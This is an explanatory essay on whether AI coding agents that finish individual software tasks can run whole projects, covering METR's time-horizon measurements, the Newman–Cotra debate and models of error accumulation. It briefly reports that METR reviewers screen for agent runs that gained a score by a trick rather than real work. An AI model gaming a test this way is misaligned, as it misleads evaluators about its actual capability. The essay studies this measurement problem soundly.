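# Does automating individual software tasks mean automating whole software projects?

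## Tasks, projects and what it means to automate each

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and tests, and continues until it judges the work done. As of late 2026, such agents finish many pieces of software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some forecasters infer that agents will soon run whole software projects. Whether they are right to infer this depends on how a project differs from a task. Here, a task is a piece of software work with a stated goal and a recognisable end, such as fixing one bug or adding one feature. A project is all the work of producing a software system and keeping it useful, including deciding what it should do.

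### One feature, from request to merge

Take a company that sells an invoicing program to small businesses. A customer writes in to ask for a button that downloads all unpaid invoices as a spreadsheet. Someone at the company likes the idea and writes it up: what the button does, which columns the spreadsheet has, who may use it. The write-up is a small specification, a statement of what the software must do. (A specification can also take the form of tests, or of an existing program to imitate.)

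A developer picks up the request and opens the repository, the shared store that holds the program's files and their full history of changes. She finds the code that lists invoices, adds the button, and writes some tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of the main program and compares the result with the right answer. For example, given three invoices, two of them unpaid, the spreadsheet should have two rows. Then she runs every test in the repository, and an old one fails. She had changed some date-formatting code to suit spreadsheets, but printed invoices use the same code and now show their dates in the wrong format. This is a regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it. She repairs it and opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that its maintainers accept or reject. A colleague reads it, points out that the export would freeze the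 page for one customer who has forty thousand invoices, and asks for a fix. She makes the fix, the colleague merges the change into the main version, and the whole task has taken about a day.

A coding agent can do most of what the developer did that day. A model by itself only produces text, so it works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions and may run many copies of it. When the model outputs a command to open a file or run the tests, the scaffold carries out the command and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model stops.

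Much of the project happened outside that day. Somebody had put the spreadsheet button ahead of the other requests, and perhaps should first have asked what customers wanted it for, since customers who copy the figures into a tax return may need the program to produce the return itself. Years earlier, somebody had designed the program, deciding where the invoices are stored, which parts rely on which others, and what happens when two people edit the same invoice at once. The program also has to work with a payment company's system and the customers' banks, and connecting them is a separate job called integration. After the merge, someone has to release the new version, which means getting it to customers without losing their data. Someone also has to operate it, and find out why the export brings down the server on the last night of the quarter. Meanwhile, the tax authority changes its rules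 and the payment company retires its old interface. Later developers also have to work around earlier changes that met an immediate need, and this extra work is called technical debt.

Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Coding benchmarks mostly contain tasks a developer might do in a day, separated from the larger project. Many use hidden tests to grade the work, which are automatic checks that the agent does not see while working. Some newer benchmarks require the agent to write an entire program.

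### How METR measures the length of a task

Benchmark results are usually percentages, and those from different benchmarks have no clear relation to each other. The newsletter Understanding AI credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with avoiding this problem by ordering tasks by how long they take people. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

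*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first establishes how long each task takes a human. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), so attempts of two and eight hours average to four hours, not five. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed to do the task while checking it for faults. The shortest tasks, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a few seconds. One of the longest is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

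Then METR runs each agent six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by a trick instead of doing the work. To the results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

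p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *p* the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and *b* a number for how steeply success falls off. The remaining letter, *h*, is the 50% horizon, since *p* is one half whenever *t* equals *h*. Suppose *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Someone who wants work done reliably should look at the one hour, and even 80% is low for work that nobody is going to check. METR gives no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

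A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 (horizon then about 2 hours 17 minutes) succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

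METR times people who are new to the code. To keep the comparison between humans and agents fair, it uses self-contained tasks based on material that neither has seen before. The developer of the invoicing program, by contrast, can draw on three years of conversations and decisions, and may finish in an hour what would take a new hire a day. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor, and warns that an eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

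The table gives some of METR's estimates using its early-2026 set of tasks. The first four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
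| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than one working day to more than eight working days. It is this wide because the set has too few hard tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those; the other lengths are estimates. When an agent passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set.

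METR has since added longer tasks. The new results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling every seven months from 2019, about half that pace. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates, so "a work week" is a rougher figure than "3 h 34 min" was.

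The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons are much more sensitive. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. But METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, found that noise in the task lengths probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

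Some doublings of the time horizon may represent more progress than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and thirty minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive, since they were all well above half an hour.

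All of this applies to software and similar work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

### Three claims and four conditions

"AI will automate software development" can mean at least three things. The *task claim* is that AI can do each task once a person has defined it. The *project claim* is that AI can deliver a whole project with no person involved. The *staffing claim* is that an employer no longer needs developers.

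Time horizons are direct evidence only for the task claim. METR's tasks are well specified and have success criteria that a computer can check, and METR calls them much cleaner than most paid work. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. OpenAI distinguishes the task claim from the project claim when describing its own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide what to deploy.

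Even the claim about individual tasks is only partly true so far. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that its agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They manage 79% of the checks on training runs but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the whole picture drawn from benchmarks is misleading. He calculates that the time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, at 80% success, are 33 times what OpenAI measured on its staff's real work and 41 times what Google measured. The size of these ratios is somewhat uncertain because Naam compares an extrapolation for one kind of task with a measurement on another, but their direction agrees with what METR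 found on messy tasks.

METR's latest tests strengthen the case that AI can automate individual tasks more than the case that it can automate whole projects. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model substantially better at tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. In its November update, METR also tested models on designing new evaluations for its own use, a task with no automatic check. METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same summary describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work and models from a year earlier as clearly below it.

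The staffing claim needs separate treatment because either it or the project claim can be true without the other. A firm might keep a developer to answer for the result even if its agents could run a project alone, or it might cut its developers from ten to two even though its agents still need supervision. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a milestone near the strong end of the staffing claim called the Automated Coder. This is an AI that a leading lab would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

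Agents could automate whole projects once their time horizons reach the length of a project. They may also be able to do so already, if the project can be divided into shorter tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because the problems could be shared among many people. If a two-year project divides into days of work as cleanly as that, present agents might be able to do it now, but if it doesn't, it could defeat an agent with a horizon of several months. METR's typical long task is hard to divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

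Even if agents could do every task that a person defines for them, four further conditions would have to hold before they could do the whole project.

Errors have to be caught before other work builds on them. The developer lost only a few minutes to her muddled dates because an old test failed. Without that test, the mistake would have reached customers, and by the time one complained, other code might have depended on it.

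Parts that agents make separately have to work together. Suppose one agent writes a spreadsheet export and another writes the import. Each part can pass its own tests even though the export writes dates with the day first and the import expects the month first.

The system has to remain workable through repeated changes. An agent can add a feature correctly but leave the code a little harder to work on, and tests of that feature won't detect this. After two hundred such features, the code may be too hard for any human or agent to extend.

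Finally, the list of tasks has to be complete. No one at the invoicing company wrote a request to find out what customers do with the spreadsheet, or to decide whether the company should be selling the product at all.

If all four conditions hold, the project claim follows from the task claim. If one fails, a person has to get involved again, and the staffing claim depends on how much of that person's time this takes. The rest of the text tests the conditions one by one, though they are not fully independent. For example, the test that would have caught the muddled dates exists only because someone put writing it on the list.

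## The dispute over whether a project is the sum of its tasks

Real software projects are harder to divide than a batch of separate maths problems but easier to divide than one long debugging job, and informed people disagree about where between the two they fall. Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create the program that became Google Docs, thinks large projects demand abilities that don't appear on any list of tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR suspects that most large projects are just a great many ordinary tasks. Both regard METR's time horizons as the best measurement available, but they disagree about what an agent with a horizon of a week or a month could do.

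### Newman's argument

In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, autumn 2025), Newman objects to the usual way of judging whether AI can do a job, which is to list the job's tasks. He argues that these lists miss skills people use a little at a time throughout the day.

Newman's main point is that people learn while doing a task. A developer who finishes one part of a large project has some new code and a slightly better understanding of the problem. She may have learned something about the existing code or found a handy way to test it. Newman also describes small nudges, each too slight to act on, that can make an engineer rethink the whole approach after twenty or so. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, none of this learning takes place.

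At the invoicing company, the developer who added the spreadsheet button learned that one customer has forty thousand invoices. Suppose she has already seen the same customer's searches time out, and next month sees its yearly report fail. Together, these may lead her to conclude that the program stores invoices in the wrong way, and that the company should fix this before adding anything else. Three agents that each repaired one symptom would have done their tasks correctly but missed that conclusion. Written notes could help, but only if the agent that repairs the search page records the customer's slow searches and a later agent connects that note with two others.

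Newman also argues that large projects need skills that small ones never require. He is answering a view he found in an unpublished forecast. On that view, an agent that can divide up its work, notice its mistakes and plan can handle longer and longer tasks by applying the same skills repeatedly. Moving from one-week to two-week tasks would then be easier than moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks, and an agent that could do a month's work might soon manage a project of any size. In reply, Newman draws on two projects in which he played a leading part.

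### Writely and Scalyr

In 2005 Newman's friend Sam Schillace had the idea that would become Google Docs. Newman, Schillace and Claudia Carpenter built a first version in about four months, or one person-year of work, and released it as Writely. Newman wrote a server to store the documents, Carpenter designed and coded the toolbar and other controls, and Schillace built the web page that tied everything together. Newman had to find a way to synchronise changes when several people edited the same document, and his partners struggled with buggy, poorly documented new browser features. But all three could keep the entire system in their heads. They fixed some problems as they came up, put off many others, and didn't worry about the long-term effects of their decisions.

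Scalyr took roughly a hundred times as much work. Newman founded the company in 2011, and over ten years a team that grew to dozens of engineers built a system for analysing logs, the records programs keep of what they do. Customers used it to find faults in complex web applications.

The system ran on thousands of servers, and the engineers could not keep up by fixing faults one at a time. Someone had to review the last month's problems, see that many were related, and find one change that would eliminate the whole category with little effort or disruption. Newman relied on years of general experience with bugs and further years with this system.

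Scalyr's largest customer abruptly left, and the company struggled to find new ones. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. It then spent several years extending that advantage. The team had to work out which parts of the server architecture to change, divide the changes into manageable steps, and find the assumptions the plan depended on and test them early.

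Performance was another difficulty, because the system had to split each job across thousands of servers, run it and combine the results within a fraction of a second, all while running other jobs. A seemingly minor code change could disrupt this process. To diagnose such problems, the engineers needed records of how work moved through the system, but recording everything would have produced more data than they could use. They had to judge which few points to monitor.

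Newman writes that he could not have done this in 2005, and that the habits that produced Writely would often have got in the way. He names abilities that large projects need and that he thought AI lacked in 2025: picking out the relevant details from a mass of information, continuing to learn from the project, and noticing which ways of working succeed. He also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who went from being a normal researcher to something like a technical lead, trying to predict obstacles, as model training grew more complicated.

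This evidence is one engineer's recollection of two projects that differed in more than size. A service that runs on thousands of servers is hard to operate even if few people built it, and Newman had six more years of experience by 2011. Some of his examples also aren't long tasks. Reading a month of fault reports and spotting the pattern might take an afternoon, although learning to spot it took years. Scalyr is therefore better evidence that big projects need knowledge and judgment than that they contain very long indivisible tasks. If knowledge is the obstacle, a longer time horizon may not remove it, but good records of the project might.

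The change of strategy is harder to fit into any list of tasks. Before the customer left, nobody would have written a ticket (an entry in a team's to-do list) to reconsider the company's main advantage.

### From two hours to 100 person-years

Important software is usually large, or becomes large as it matures. Newman therefore sets the bar for full automation of software engineering at projects of 100 person-years or more. To guess when agents will reach it, he extends METR's trend. The best models of the time had a 50% horizon of about two hours. With a working year of 2,000 hours, 100 person-years is 200,000 hours, so the number of doublings needed is

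log₂(200,000 / 2) = log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6

Newman rounds this to 16 doublings, which would take until the beginning of 2035 at METR's long-run pace of one every seven months. Getting from a 50% success rate to full competence might take a few more years, which puts automated software engineering in the late 2030s. METR also had preliminary evidence of a faster pace, a doubling every four months, which would move the date to the early 2030s. Newman warns against taking these dates too seriously because they all rest on one graph from one study.

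A year later, the starting point is now the 40-hour work week that Faisal reported, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Going from 40 hours to 200,000 hours is a 5,000-fold increase, or 12.3 doublings. The table repeats the calculation for both starting points and for projects the size of Writely and Scalyr. All dates are for a 50% success rate.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | One person-year (Writely) | 100 person-years (Scalyr) |
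|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, autumn 2025 | 7 months | late 2031 | mid-2035 |
| 2 hours, autumn 2025 | 4 months | early 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | early 2030 | early 2034 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The seven-month trend implied a horizon of 32 hours in March 2028, but models appear to have passed that about a year and a half early. A small part of the gain comes from METR's revision of its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than an hour.

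The projected date depends far less on the starting horizon than on the doubling time. If the 40 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the size of systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the date moves by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. Nobody has measured the doubling time for tasks anywhere near 200,000 hours. Fithian found that some doublings are much easier than others, in data that ended well short of a month's work, so the pace may not hold for much longer tasks. If large projects demand new skills, as Newman argues, progress should slow as agents reach them, and a straight extension of the trend would give dates that are too early.

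The calculation gives yet another result when it starts from real work. Udinmwen reported a 46% success rate on OpenAI's own research tasks, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on such work in late 2026, about the same horizon Newman started from a year earlier. Nearly all of the 16.6 doublings would remain, and at 3.6 months each they would take until late 2031. They may well take longer. Naam points out that OpenAI's real-work horizon, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

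Newman also used the trend to judge OpenAI's newly announced target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He called the target clearly inconsistent with the trend and thought meeting it would take a major breakthrough. In September 2026 OpenAI reported strong progress towards the same date. If a 40-hour horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches about 870 hours in March 2028, or five months of one person's work. A language model researcher had commented on the Second Thoughts essay that the average project in the field takes three to four months, and that even major ones rarely take more than nine. By that standard OpenAI's target is no longer far from the trend, at least for smaller projects and for results that are easy to check.

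Newman has become less certain too. In spring 2026 he discussed his tools and forecasts on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*. By then he had about fifteen personal software projects under way with coding agents. After a larger company bought Scalyr in 2021, his job had been to replace the data storage and search engine underneath that company's main product, and the host asked how agents would have changed that work. The product took in billions of events a day, probably trillions, and the company was about to go public and could not risk a disruption. One team knew the new engine, another knew the old one, and nobody understood the whole system. When the company asked what its cloud computing would cost the following year, Newman's team could not get the information it needed about customers' searches,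 because the one or two engineers who might have known were too busy to answer.

Newman said that today he would give agents a hundred questions about the data and have them write a hundred tools and a hundred reports, then a summary of the reports. If an agent got something wrong, the product would keep running. He would not yet let agents write the new engine's code without close human review, though he wondered whether that would change in a year or two. His plan concedes something to the other side. His essay had treated knowledge of a system as something engineers build up over years of working on it, but here agents would collect much of it in parallel, although someone would still have to choose the questions.

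He still thought AI was "quite a ways" from matching the full range of human expertise, but added that this might now mean only five years. He found it frustratingly hard to give good examples of what AI could not do, and worried a little that his instinct was wrong.

### Cotra's argument

Cotra reached nearly the opposite view in March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 upset her January forecasts. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, her Planned Obsolescence post reprinted on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how tasks change as they get longer.

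A typical one-hour task, such as finding out why a test fails, is almost impossible to split among several people. If one person adds a line that prints a value, another reads the error message and a third edits the code, none of them knows enough to choose the next step. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts still depend on each other, as the rules of the game do on how the graphics work. It is probably quickest for one person to write the whole game.

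A month's work, by contrast, can be split up. A team building an online shop can give the checkout to one person and the inventory screen to another, and may benefit from writing down how the parts fit together. Projects of several person-years nearly always can and should be broken up. Cotra finds it hard to think of work that intrinsically takes a year, except perhaps a mathematician's long struggle with one conjecture. She suggests that most big software projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks" that look like one long one.

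In the extreme version, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal. Other agents would each do a piece, and all of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project. By METR's latest figures, an 80-hour horizon is only one doubling away, but that horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, and doing such tasks consistently would require a far higher one.

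Writely fits this picture quite well. Its three founders split the work into a server, a set of controls and a web page, apparently without much planning, and had a product in four months. But they also kept the entire system in mind, which the workers in the extreme version would not do. Members of a human team that divides up a month's work still talk to each other and remember the previous month. Writely's success shows that people can share such a project, but agents that start afresh with each ticket might do much worse.

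Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work, for much the same reason. Even well-organised teams gain a lot when everyone has a feel for the bigger picture that the tickets don't capture. She guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that feel might take two months. That is about 330 hours, roughly eight times the current horizon, and at the current pace agents would reach it in autumn 2027. But if planning always took a third of the total, a project of Scalyr's size would need more than thirty person-years of planning, which agents could do only if the planning can also be divided. Cotra also sees a practical advantage in agents being so cheap and patient that they could do far more documentation and progress-tracking than any human team would put up with.

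Cotra's evidence is mostly about long tasks, and only partly about whether they can be split into smaller ones. METR's set at the time had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. Cotra also mentions agents that had written a browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but much better than a 12-hour horizon would suggest. She infers that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software.

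We would expect that result if long jobs consisted of shorter ones. But a precise specification also leaves the agent few decisions about what to build and makes mistakes easier to detect. We therefore can't tell from the compiler whether agents succeeded because the work could be divided or because they had so little to decide along the way.

Her forecasts for METR's less precisely specified tasks have had mixed results. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours. The 40 hours reported in November matches her 80th percentile from January but is well below her March guess. Even then, she thought it would take "an aggressive read of the evidence" to expect full automation of software engineering within the year.

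### Solo time and team time

A colleague of Cotra's, whom she calls Tom, has proposed a different way to measure difficulty. METR measures a task by how long one person needs to do it. Tom suggests using the calendar time that a large team would need. If a maths test has a hundred questions of thirty seconds each, one pupil needs fifty minutes, but a hundred pupils could finish it in thirty seconds. The second figure better reflects how hard the test is. The two measures are nearly the same for tasks of up to about 20 hours, so METR had no need to choose between them, but they may diverge quickly for longer tasks.

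Newman's two projects roughly show the difference between measuring a project in solo time and in team time. Writely took one person-year but only four calendar months, or about 670 working hours. Scalyr took 100 person-years and ten calendar years, or 20,000 working hours. Scalyr is therefore 100 times as long as Writely in solo time, but 30 times as long in team time. Using team time cuts the distance from a 40-hour horizon to Scalyr from 12.3 doublings to 9, which at the current pace brings Newman's forecast forward by only a year, from mid-2030 to mid-2029. These calendar times are upper limits, since a larger team might have been faster and a company spends part of any decade finding customers. For Cotra's trenchcoat argument to hold, though, a big enough team would have to have been able to build Scalyr in weeks.

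If long tasks are mostly collections of short ones, as Tom suggests, agents that master the short ones should suddenly become able to do much longer ones. The horizon in solo time would then grow faster than exponentially, and Planned Obsolescence put the start of this at about February or March 2026. By November the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, at most a slight acceleration from the roughly four months usually quoted for the earlier chart. However, METR's tasks are a poor test for a larger acceleration, because METR leaves out work that splits trivially into independent pieces.

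The same rule reveals a problem with Newman's calculation. METR would place Scalyr at 200,000 hours only if nobody could split the project up, which is the point in dispute. If Cotra is right, agents need a horizon only as long as the largest piece that can't be split up, which might be a few weeks of coding or a couple of months of planning rather than 200,000 hours.

### How to find out who is right

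Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a task. The claim that agents can do a project if they can do all its tasks is trivially true if the tasks include everything anyone did at Scalyr, even realising that speed was the thing to sell. But nobody has shown that agents can do all of those tasks, because benchmarks contain hardly any of that kind. If the tasks are only the tickets, there is good evidence that agents can do many of them, but doing them all would not guarantee a successful project. Scalyr could have closed every ticket and still gone out of business with the wrong product. Forecasts go wrong when they use evidence about tickets to conclude that agents can do everything a project requires.

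Planning and integration are the contested cases. "Divide this feature into tickets" and "make the export and the import agree on dates" each have a stated goal and a recognisable end, so Cotra can count both as tasks and give them to manager agents. Newman would reply that a good plan depends on what the planner learned while doing earlier tickets. The two views therefore disagree on the factual question of whether an agent that has not done the work can plan it well from written records.

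An experiment could test this by having two groups of agents, all running the same model, build the same large program. In one group, agents would start each ticket with only the project's code and notes. In the other, they would also carry over everything they had seen on earlier tickets. If Newman is right, the second group will do better, and its lead will grow with the size of the project. If good notes let the first group do as well even on very large programs, Cotra's argument would look stronger.

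Old projects could supply evidence with less effort. Many teams keep their tickets for years, so a researcher could compare the original plan with the work people ended up doing. A project that is a chain of ordinary tasks should mostly follow its plan, or change it for outside reasons such as a new law. If plans often changed because of something a developer discovered halfway through a ticket, that would support Newman. Companies that use agents could also record when and why a person steps in. If people step in to repair faulty code, that would suggest the agents are unreliable. If they change the plan because of something they learned from the code, that would suggest the project was not a list of tasks to begin with.

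Newsroom America reported that AI-designed evaluations at METR failed. This fits Newman's claim that judgment is a separate obstacle from coding skill. It also suggests that person-years are a poor measure of that obstacle, since designing an evaluation takes far less than 100 person-years.

The most direct test would compare projects of 50, 500 and 5,000 tickets, keeping the tickets the same size. If the tickets are separable, a larger project should need more work but no new abilities. The experimenters would have to establish the cause of each failure, though, because even separable tickets create more chances for an uncaught mistake as their number grows.

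## How errors accumulate or get corrected over a long job

Suppose an agent has to complete 100 tickets in a row and gets each one right with 99% probability, and that a single mistake ruins the project. If mistakes on different tickets are independent, we multiply the hundred probabilities together. A job of *n* steps, each right with probability *p*, succeeds with probability

P = p^n

and 0.99^100 is about 0.37. An agent that hardly ever fails at a ticket would fail at nearly two such projects in three.

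Real teams do better because they catch most of their mistakes. Let *d* be the share of errors that someone catches and repairs before other work depends on them. A step then does lasting damage only if the agent makes an error and nobody catches it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). The whole job succeeds with probability

P = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))^n

With *d* = 0.9, the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the same job succeeds about 90% of the time. Without checking, the agent would have to get 99.9% of its tickets right to match that rate.

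A job has a 50% chance of success when it is roughly 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − d)) steps long, where p is the success rate per step and d is the share of errors caught. Halving either the error rate or the share of missed errors therefore doubles that length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this kind of arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Without error checking, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% lengthens the 50% job from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks tiny on a short test.

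They also found that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents that make long series of business decisions. Their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered after a first error. An uncaught error can therefore spoil its own step and make later steps more likely to fail.

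### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford applied the same reasoning to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a job in human working time instead of steps and supposes that the agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of it. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

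Under this law, an agent's chance of success halves with each additional *h* of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 2^−10, or about 0.1%, chance of completing a 160-hour job (about a month's work for one person), because the job is ten half-lives long.

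The formula also predicts the ratios between an agent's horizons at different success rates. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 14 minutes for the agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives ratios between a quarter and a sixth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a tenth.

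Some of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon became 9 hours and its 80% horizon a little over 2 hours. A separate correction for errors in the task lengths gave 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. Both corrections bring the ratio closer to Ord's 0.32, but neither reaches it.

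A low ratio suggests that the risk is highest at the start of a task and then declines. Hamilton (2026) allowed for this by fitting a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how machines fail. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's formula. If *k* is above 1, the risk rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls, so the longer something has survived, the longer it will probably keep surviving. Hamilton's estimates of *k* are mostly around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. Because of these estimates, Ord gave up the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

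Predictions about long jobs depend heavily on the choice of curve. The table applies Ord's formula, the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve to an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The logistic curve appears twice, with its steepness *b* set to 1 to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio and to 0.6 to match Opus 4.6's.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Chance of completing a 160-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 5 h 9 min | 0.1% |
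| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 6% |
| Logistic, *b* = 1 | 4 h | 9% |
| Logistic, *b* = 0.6 | 1 h 35 min | 20% |

Estimates of the chance of successfully completing a month's work range from one in a thousand to one in five. METR's early-2026 set had no task longer than 30 hours, so its data can't show which estimate is closest. The curves also differ at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, at a twentieth of what the logistic fit gives, and calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

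### Falling risk or easier tasks?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot establish that the risk of failure falls during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape as a falling risk. If the risk did fall, an agent that got through the difficult first week of a project would be at lower risk afterwards.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of all tasks and ten hours on the easy half. The risk of failure stays constant within each task. For the whole set, the 50% horizon is 2 hours 36 minutes and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24, which is almost exactly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The risk seems to fall over time because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay. METR's all-or-nothing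 results for GPT-5 on most tasks near its horizon also suggest large differences between tasks.

In this example, doubling the length of any project would still square its chance of success, as in the simple formula. The 20% in the table would then mainly reflect that some month-long projects are easy for agents, and an employer would want to know which ones.

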